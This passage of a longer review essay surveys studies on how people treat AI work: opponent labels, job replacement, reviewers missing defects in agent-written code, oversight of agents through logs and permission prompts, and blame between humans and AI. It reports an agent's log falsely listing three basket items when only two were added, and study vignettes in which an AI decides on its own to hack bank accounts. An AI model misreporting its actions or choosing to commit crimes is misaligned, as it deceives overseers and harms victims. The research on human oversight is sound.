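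After 30 rounds, 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human. Ferraz and Houf infer that the label effects don't require people to believe they face a human. But participants may have believed the description while they were bidding and changed their minds by the time they were asked. The minority who still believed it at the end could also have produced much of the effect.

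Another weakness is that the researchers assigned descriptions to whole sessions rather than to individuals. The session with the certain human label ran before all the others, because its bids supplied the training data for the AI agents. The researchers can't fully rule out that the people who signed up for that session differed from those who came weeks later.

### What the AI agents changed

Facing either agent lowered the median price by 9.3 points, whatever the participants had read. In the first round, the median price was about 75 against an agent and 47 between two people, but by the third or fourth round it was lower against an agent.

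People didn't bid less in total against the agents, but they answered fewer bids and raised more often while ahead. This was sensible because the agents never conceded when only one step behind, so a participant could win only by getting further ahead. The lower prices seem to have come from the agents' bidding.

Pairs with an agent were also less likely to reach a truce, and both sides finished ahead in only 5% of them. Both agents had learned from 206 human pairs, of whom only 28 had managed it, so they had few examples to copy. Other machines can sustain cooperation when designed for it, as S++ did in the prisoner's dilemma. These results cover only two agents, and a different one could have the opposite effect.

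The two agents lowered prices by almost the same amount, although one was trained to imitate people and the other to play well. But the descriptions "trained to imitate humans" and "trained to play optimally" produced effects about 9 points apart, so people reacted to the difference in wording.

This matters for disclosure because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system but leaves open how to describe it. An auction company that earns more from high bids would have a reason to avoid the word "optimal", while a bidder who wants rivals to hold back would have a reason to use it, and both descriptions could be true. The stakes here were pennies, though, and professional buyers who stand to lose their firm's money may pay less attention to a label.

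### When people try harder against a machine

Some experiments suggest the opposite. Timmerman, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Individuals expend more effort to compete against robots than humans*, showed 48 people videos of humans and robots either cooperating or competing, then had them play a game with the humans and robots they had watched. Participants put more effort into playing against robots than against humans, especially after the competitive videos. Their attitudes towards the robots didn't change.

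Corgnet and colleagues found the reverse among envious workers, who tried harder alongside people. But nobody on the assembly line had to beat the robot, and seeing others compete with a robot may suggest that it is something to beat. The newer study had only 48 participants, so it is weak evidence that people generally try harder against robots, but it is a reason to test whether the way the situation is presented affects effort.

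Losing to a machine can also motivate people. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes experiments that Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand ran with about 75 students each. In one, students solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test, supposedly against an "artificial agent" that was really a recorded video of a pulsating blob. After 24 puzzles, the researchers used invented scores to tell some students that the agent had beaten them and others that they had beaten it. They told a third group nothing.

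In the second round, students who thought they had lost reached correct answers faster than the other two groups, though they didn't get more answers right. The researchers suggest that losing to a computer sets a standard to beat without threatening people's self-image as much as losing to a person would. The experiment had no human opponent, so it can't show whether losing to a machine is less threatening.

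These results may differ from those with the robot arm because the students' contest looked less hopeless. The students had lost one round and could hope to win the next, whereas people facing the fastest robot knew before they began that they could not match its projected score. In Spatola and Normand's experiments, students who felt threatened by the agent were also more likely to think that it could improve and outscore them by even more. A slightly better machine could therefore motivate people, while one that is far better or keeps improving could discourage them. An experiment could test this by gradually increasing the lead of an opponent labelled as either human or machine.

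### Losing a job to a robot

Workers may lose their jobs to machines. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked participants to imagine a company that planned to replace employees with either new staff or robots. According to Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 67% preferred human replacements when they considered the situation as observers, but only 40% did when they imagined that their own job was at risk.

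Emotions followed the same pattern. People felt more sadness, anger and frustration when somebody else was replaced by a robot rather than by another person, but less when they themselves were. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. Similar effects appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, so the result is less likely to reflect only a failure to imagine how losing a job would feel.

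Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-worth. If a company hires another person to do your job, it seems to have judged that person better than you. People compare themselves less with machines, so they see being replaced by a robot as less of a judgment on their talent. The threat to self-worth was also smaller when people imagined being replaced by an employee who relied on AI. This fits the lack of envy on the assembly line, where workers who hated to fall behind other people didn't mind falling behind a robot.

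The letter-counting experiment complicates this account. The students thought less of their own ability after working opposite a faster robot, so people do compare themselves with machines to some extent. The robot did the same task at the same table, which may have made the comparison hard to avoid. A human rival might have hurt their confidence more, but the experiment didn't include one.

People saw replacement by a robot as worse for their economic future than replacement by a person, presumably because a machine that can do one job may soon be able to do similar ones elsewhere. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that the threat to self-worth consistently outweighed this worry. The studies date from 2019 or earlier, and that balance could change, because someone who doubts that any employer will need their skills again may care less about how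 the dismissal reflects on them.

Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggests that retraining will help people who lose their jobs to robots more than support for their self-esteem will. He also thinks employee representatives could conceivably resist automation less than outsourcing. The first suggestion follows fairly directly from the results. The second is more doubtful, because observers in the same studies were more upset when robots replaced other people than when humans did. When a company automates one department, a union's members are mostly observers, so they might resist more strongly than the colleagues who are being replaced.

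## How carefully people check AI work in the 2020s

Workers who share a task with a machine often finish by checking its output. The differences described so far suggest that they might check it less carefully than a colleague's work, because they may feel that less is at stake and because a missed error lets no colleague down. A long run of good results may also make further checking seem pointless. This can happen with a careful colleague too, though a reliable machine may produce longer runs.

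People tend to rely on an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, so a reviewer who has caught one error in AI work might check more strictly for others.

### Circuit boards that a robot has already inspected

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the picture the student had examined. About half of the students worked alone. The rest checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found.

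The robot marked the first 240 pictures perfectly, then missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

Both groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered around 90% of it. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw. If so, a supervisor who timed them or watched their screens would not have noticed a problem.

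The evidence for the difference is modest. The paper gives a p-value of 0.029, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 on a two-sided test. The result could also be due to the rarity of unmarked defects, whether a robot or a person had made the marks, because people generally get worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Students working alone came across a new defect in about one picture in four, while those following the robot had seen 240 pictures in a row with no unmarked defects.

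### The same habit with human partners

People also put less effort into checking when they follow another person. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched images resembling mammograms, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, but they still found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

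Cymek also describes a proofreading experiment in which the second reader spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already read it. This did not happen when the first reader was less reliable. A run of good results can therefore make people careless about checking human work as well.

One earlier experiment compared human and robot partners, though the task didn't involve checking work. According to Cymek and colleagues, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people put cotton balls into gift bags while working alone, with another person or with a robot. Participants tended to report the least effort when working with the robot, but they filled as many bags as in the other conditions and made no more mistakes. This only weakly supports the idea that people try less hard with a machine because they have no colleague to let down.

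### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If good results make people less careful, a more accurate machine might get worse supervision. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this mathematically and tested the model on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or examine the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort subtracts 0.2, so examining an application is worth 0.8. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter does better to examine every application, and every decision is right. The recruiter does better to accept the AI's advice if it is right 85% of the time, but then 15% of decisions are wrong.

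The better AI thus leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter has behaved sensibly and is better off. The employer loses, because it wants correct decisions and doesn't bear the effort of examining candidates. In the full model, the AI is more certain about some candidates than others, and the recruiter examines only the doubtful ones.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online platform to judge 44 job applications each and pick candidates with strong mathematical skills. The applications described real people whose skills an international survey had measured. Three groups of recruiters received advice from an AI and knew how accurate it was, while a fourth received none. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table gives approximate results for the last 32 applications, since the first 12 were for practice, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention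 check.

| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. That difference is clear, but it doesn't look much like inattention among recruiters with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. An explanation needs to account for why the weaker AI slowed people down.

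The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions has less support. The share of correct decisions hardly differed between the two groups (p = 0.52). The claim depends on a second measure, which gives more credit for correct decisions that recruiters felt confident about. The difference on that measure is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) makes a more basic objection, that the recruiters lowered accuracy to 74% when the AI alone was right 85% of the time. The figures in the table imply that they overruled about a quarter of its recommendations, and that about 70% of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They also left about half of the AI's mistakes in place. They sometimes trusted the AI too much, but more often they were too confident in their own judgment, much like the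 clinicians who found too many exceptions to Meehl's formulas. The model leaves out such mistakes because in it anyone who makes an effort gets the right answer.

Collins also notes that the instructions said one AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the other had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording as much as to the percentages. A replication could give both groups the same description and change only the percentage.

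### Hidden defects in working code

Much of the AI work that people now check is computer code. AI agents plan and carry out a whole task instead of answering one question at a time. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through one leading company's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

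Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people check code written by an AI agent. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could submit a program only after it passed the checks, but they knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

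In one task, an AI agent had to write a program that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its program ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its work, might not have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance would not have been zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. Few of the failures came from not checking at all. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

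| Stage reached | Hidden defects (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Tested or examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people checked something, but not anything that could have gone wrong in that task. Five times, someone had evidence of the defect on screen and didn't realise what it meant.

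People were poor at telling when they had failed to fix a defect. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in these programs as in the ones they had fixed.

Another question, which asked participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked, was more informative. Ratings averaged 4.1 when participants fixed the hidden defect and 3.5 when they didn't. A rating was useful mainly in comparison with the same person's other ratings, since people who always gave high ratings were no more careful than people who gave low ones. People who fixed a defect also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and paused more between bursts of typing. These differences partly reflect what happened after people found the defect, since repairing it takes time and may well feel thorough.

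Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The task mattered even more than skill. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the billing program but only 8% of those in another. The overall rate, also 39%, therefore depends on which defects the study included and is not a general rate at which people find flaws in AI code.

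### Whether a visible failure wakes people up

The experiment also tested whether one obvious mistake makes people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came directly after the program that failed its checks, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between.

These results are weak evidence that a failure alerts people and a single success lulls them again. The surprising figure, 9%, has the least data behind it. It comes from six people, and the difference only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.046). Participants who met the hidden defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39% of them. The 50% is not much higher, so there is little sign that the failure made people more alert than they would otherwise have been. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

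Feedback had a clearer effect. After the first round, participants learned how their three programs had really performed. They had fixed 28% of the hidden defects in that round, and they fixed 51% in the next. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant who had failed a task without knowing it began to look for a trap in the questions. An office worker who gets bad news about one piece of AI work has less reason to suspect a trap.

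### How many flaws remain

A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily leave fewer flaws in the finished work. Suppose that a colleague's program contains 10 flaws and a reviewer catches 80% of them, while an AI's program contains only 4 and the reviewer catches 39%. Apart from the 39%, these numbers are invented. The flaws that remain are

colleague: 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2

AI: 4 × (1 − 0.39) ≈ 2.4

The AI's program has fewer than half as many flaws as the colleague's before review, but more afterward. The reviewer would have to catch half of the AI's flaws to leave as few as remain in the colleague's program.

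Students inspecting circuit boards, by contrast, missed fewer defects when they checked after a robot than when they worked alone. Alone, they missed about 19 of the 96 defects. The robot missed 5, and the students who checked after it found 3.3 of those, leaving 1.7. These students may have been less attentive, but the robot's accuracy more than made up for it. Whether a machine reduces errors overall depends on how much it improves the work and how much it weakens the checking, and in most workplaces nobody has measured either.

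### Reading an agent's account of its work

Many AI agents list the steps they took, so a reviewer can look for the point where something went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how useful these lists are in three studies at Microsoft Research, with 12 people in each. The agent used a web browser to shop or look things up.

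In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In a simpler task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to a task after doing something else.

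The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a summary based on what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. But an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan, and an outline of the plan does not show them.

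For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, with an effect size of 0.65. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18, too little to distinguish from no change in such a small study. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display (0.85). A clearer explanation may therefore save reviewers time but make them more confident in the agent when they miss its errors.

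Sometimes several answers are defensible, so a reviewer has no error to find. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

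Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This was deference rather than carelessness, since neither option was wrong, and a persuasive human assistant might have had the same influence. But an employer would have learned very little by asking the specialists whether the AI had affected their conclusions.

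### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents often ask a person's permission before they delete files or send data elsewhere, and records of these requests show how people supervise agents in real work. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

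Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but some users interrupted the agent because it was slow or because they wanted to do the next part themselves, not because they had caught a mistake. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, so some increase in interruptions would follow from this switch alone. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

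These data don't show what users missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

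Anthropic benefits commercially if people appear to be poor at approving things, because it published the test while announcing that an automatic check would replace most manual approvals by default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. With over a thousand testers, the low overall rate can't be due to chance. The decline over time is less certain, because people who have dealt with 50 requests may be the sort who click quickly.

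In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone isn't good evidence that many click by reflex, as Anthropic takes it to be, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, which is better evidence of how carefully they check. People may reject a plan for reasons of taste, but they must have read it to do so. They seem to pay attention when a question is rare and concerns the whole task, and much less when it is one of many small ones that day. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests switched off, so many people avoid the small questions altogether.

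### Would people check a colleague's work more carefully?

These studies rarely include a human comparison, which is their main weakness. The programmers never reviewed a colleague's code, the recruiters never received a colleague's advice, and the testers never approved a colleague's commands. They may have been just as careless with people's work. A good test of the label's effect would give reviewers the same program with hidden defects, and tell some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. A separate comparison would need real human and AI code, because the two may contain different kinds of flaws.

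Of the three possible reasons for weak checking, a run of good results has the most support. It fits the circuit board findings, the decline among Anthropic's testers and the proofreading experiment, where the reliable partner was human. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described checking the AI's work at first, then deciding to leave it alone once it seemed to be doing well. People respond this way to both machines and humans, but the effect would weaken the checking of AI work in particular if AI systems give people longer runs of apparent success.

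Perceived stakes may also affect how carefully people check. One of the programmers said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. Other interviewees said the same about their everyday work. But no experiment here varied the stakes, and people presumably also skim a colleague's work when it doesn't matter much.

The absence of a colleague to let down is the explanation with the least support. The interviewed users adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They did not mention letting somebody down, although people may not notice a pressure that is missing. The assembly-line workers in Corgnet and colleagues' study did produce more when a person was next in line, but that person depended on their work. When someone reviews a program, the people who depend on the review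 are usually the program's eventual users, who are the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A colleague's presence could even make checking worse. Cymek cites interviews in which hospital staff described deference to authority as one of the risks in double-checking doses of medicine. A junior nurse, for example, may hesitate to question a senior one. Reviewers don't face this social pressure when they correct a machine, which might make some of them more critical of AI work.

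### Planted errors

Planting errors for reviewers to find is one way to keep them alert. At airports, software inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of some bags, because screeners who almost never see a real threat are more likely to miss one. The same method could work for AI output. Someone would add known flaws to a small share of it and later tell reviewers which ones they missed.

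The evidence supports routinely planting errors only indirectly. In the cockpit simulations of the early 1990s, people caught more of a computer's failures when its reliability varied than when it was constant. The programmers fixed nearly twice as many hidden defects after learning their first-round results. Neither experiment tested the method itself, and if the result for programs that came after a correct one is right, the effect of a single planted error would wear off very quickly.

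Planted errors can also measure how well people check. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted flaws, an employer can estimate that the reviewer also finds about 60% of similar real ones. This would be much better than asking reviewers how confident they are, but the estimate depends on which flaws the employer plants. An employer would have estimated that the programmers caught 75% of defects after planting ones like the defect in the billing program, but 8% after planting the hardest kind.

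Using a less accurate AI to keep people alert would be a less efficient version of the same idea. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes do better with lower-quality AI, but in the experiment it raised the share of correct decisions by at most one percentage point, and each application took 50% longer. Planted errors, at least, are removed before the work is used.

### Second reviewers and independent checks

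Two reviewers who each independently find 70% of flaws would together find 91%, because both would miss the same flaw only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Cymek gives this calculation and explains why real pairs often fall short of it. In one study of people monitoring an automated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked so much less than a person working alone that the pair together checked no more than one person. A second reviewer can still be worth having, since pairs in the mammogram experiments found more targets than individuals did.

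Hiding the first person's findings from the second seems to help. In a simulated chemical quality check, second inspectors cut back their checking substantially when they saw a reliable partner's ratings, but not when those ratings were hidden. In the first mammogram experiment, where inspectors couldn't see each other's marks, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort. Members of pairs searched longer than people working alone and found more targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

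Reviewers of AI work could do something similar by deciding what a correct answer would look like before they see the machine's. For the billing program, they would write down that a charge and an equal refund must come to zero. Most of the programmers who failed had checked something, so requiring more checks would probably have changed little, but a list of specific things to test might have helped them check what mattered. Preparing such a list takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and people often turn to an AI because they are short of one or the other.

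## Who is held responsible when people and machines decide together

When a reviewer approves an AI's work and it later harms someone, the reviewer is easy to blame. But the mistake may have started in the software, and the reviewer may have had little chance of noticing it. Researchers worry both that nobody will be held responsible in such cases and that the wrong person will be.

### Nobody in control, or the nearest human

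A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible for it. The idea dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make such situations common. We normally hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. A manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining how the product behaves. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

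A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to its building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The building's owner never told the lift to do that. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors.

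One objection is that somebody chose to sell a lift that learns by trial and error. Matthias accepts that the maker might be at fault for failing to warn buyers, but treats that as a separate matter. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that full traceability is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, yet people there can still be responsible for decisions about design, deployment and governance. This makes the gap look much narrower, because somebody decided that the system was ready to use even if nobody controlled a particular output.

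*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and paid less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on that model. The cockpit controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count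 as the pilot's failure.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the automatic braking that came with the vehicle. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

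Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, and the operators did make mistakes, so the cases can't show that the public blames operators too much. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. Experiments can vary such details one at a time.

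### Cars with two drivers

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) used stories about cars in which one driver steers while a second monitors and can take over. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the second driver wrongly overrides a safe course and kills a pedestrian. In others, the first driver steers toward the pedestrian and the second fails to step in.

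When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the average rating was about 86 for a human who intervened wrongly and 82 for a machine that did. Drivers who had done nothing wrong got about 20. (The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and those for the machine combine the car with its manufacturer.)

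When a human and a machine shared the driving and both failed, people blamed the human more. In the second study, when the human was driving and the machine should have stepped in, the human received a blame rating of about 73 and the machine 49. When the machine was driving and the human should have stepped in, the human received about 70 and the machine 60. A machine that made the same mistake with no human driver received 76.

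Part of this drop in blame for the machine is reasonable, because a car that drives itself has nobody else to share the blame. But sharing doesn't explain why people blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed. Low expectations of the machine don't explain it either, since participants rated the two as equally competent. The difference did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly, and that legislation may be a safer way to regulate these cars than lawsuits.

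*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing Elish's idea directly. People wanted machines to have a manual mode even when it cost more and the AI mode was more efficient. But when the AI made a mistake, observers blamed the human more if a manual mode existed, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. This may be because observers saw the human as more of a cause of the harm and could more easily imagine the human preventing it.

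The person had no more real control with a useless manual mode than with none, so the extra blame for having one looks unfair. A duty to stay alert when there is a manual mode could justify some of that blame, but only where an alert person could have acted in time.

### A team mistake with no known culprit

Stories about cars usually make clear what each driver did, but in an office, people may know only that a team got something wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications. One member was the participant or another employee, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but not which member was behind it.

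Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility. In the table, 50 is an even split and 100 puts all the responsibility on the participant or employee.

| Whose share | The team's mistake | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| Participant's own | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| Participant's own | Discriminatory lending (later study) | 56 | 45 |
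| Another employee's | Discriminatory lending (later study) | 64 | 55 |
| Another employee's | Falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
| Another employee's | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher in every row when the teammate was an AI, and the result was much the same for trivial filing errors as for fraud.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI did, and this accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points in the study that measured autonomy. They also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but that did not account for the effect. The comparison slightly favored autonomy, though, because participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on a slider between the two teammates, but rated mind on a separate scale for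 only one teammate. Answers to similar questions tend to correlate partly because the questions are similar.

The slider may also have produced some of the main effect. Participants who think software can't be responsible for anything had no way to blame the bank or the developer, so they had to push the slider to the human's end. In the coal mine experiment described earlier, about a fifth of participants rejected the idea of blaming a robot. If a fifth of the people here gave the human everything and the rest split the responsibility evenly, the average would be

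0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

That is 10 points above an even split, about the size of the effect. Answers also varied far more with an AI teammate than with a human one, as expected if a minority gave extreme answers. The human still ends up with more of the responsibility, but perhaps because a minority of people refuse to blame software at all rather than because most people shift a little blame.

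### Who chose the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided this problem by asking people to rate each party separately. In their stories, one party gives an instruction and another hacks bank accounts to carry it out. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
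|---|---|---|
| Human orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only the human or only the AI had the idea of hacking, people put most of the blame on the one who had it. When one ordered the crime and the other knowingly carried it out, people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. They gave 94 points of blame to a human who decided to hack and 74 to an AI that made the same decision.

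In another version, the AI's developer had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. People saw the developer as a major cause of the theft and then held the user less responsible, especially if the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So when an AI acts on its own, people still seem to hold someone responsible, including the developer if the story mentions one. But they also put a good deal of blame on the AI, which can't compensate the people whose money it took.

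The description of the system also affected blame. When Carro and Lagnado presented the AI as a language model that gave directions to a separate tool, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A lawyer could presumably exploit this in court by describing a system in more or less detail.

### Why the results differ

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using driving, medical or military stories in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever of them had violated a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. There was no sign that they favoured either humans or machines.

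Differences in what readers knew about the mistake explain much of the disagreement between these studies. If a story identifies a single culprit, as in Meier and colleagues' studies and Awad and colleagues' wrongful interventions, people mostly blame that culprit. If both parties failed or nobody knows which one did, people judge by who they assume was in charge, usually the human. A manual mode seems to strengthen that assumption.

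This doesn't explain why people blamed a human hacker more than an AI hacker when the story made it clear that each was guilty. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, whereas a bad medical or driving decision may be an honest error. Earlier research suggests that people care more about intentions when they judge humans than when they judge machines, so they might judge the two differently for a deliberate crime but not for an error. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying intention within the same story.

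After a real accident, the cause is often unknown for weeks or months. Operators are probably most exposed to unfair blame during that time, because people know little except who was present. The Therac-25 case is consistent with this, since the public heard about the accidents only after investigators had found the fault.

### Excuses for oneself

People may hold an AI more responsible for a wrong when they committed it themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, reported three studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had consulted an AI adviser, then kept $8 of $10 and given a stranger $2. They rated the behaviour from −50 to 50. When the AI had called the split ethical, participants gave themselves −12 and Riley −21, but when it had called the split unethical, the ratings were −18 and −13.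 People therefore seem to accept an AI's approval as an excuse mainly for themselves, and they judge themselves more harshly than others for ignoring its disapproval.

In another story, a self-driving Tesla on its "Assertive" setting hit a pedestrian. Participants judged themselves only about 3 points less harshly than they judged another owner. They also attributed slightly more awareness to the car when it was their own.

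These results need not contradict Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that participants took more responsibility on themselves when their teammate was an AI. Dong and Bocian compared judgements of oneself and of others, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. One of Nyilasy and colleagues' studies made both comparisons. Participants gave themselves 8 points less responsibility than they gave another employee when the teammate was an AI, and 10 points less when it was a human, so they favoured themselves no more with an AI teammate than with a human one. Dong and Bocian did not test a human adviser, so we can't tell whether a person's approval would have had the same effect.

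### Telling a machine to cheat

All these participants judged imaginary events. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) instead studied what people do when they can earn money by having a machine lie for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible was 60, so lying could earn them at most 25 cents more.

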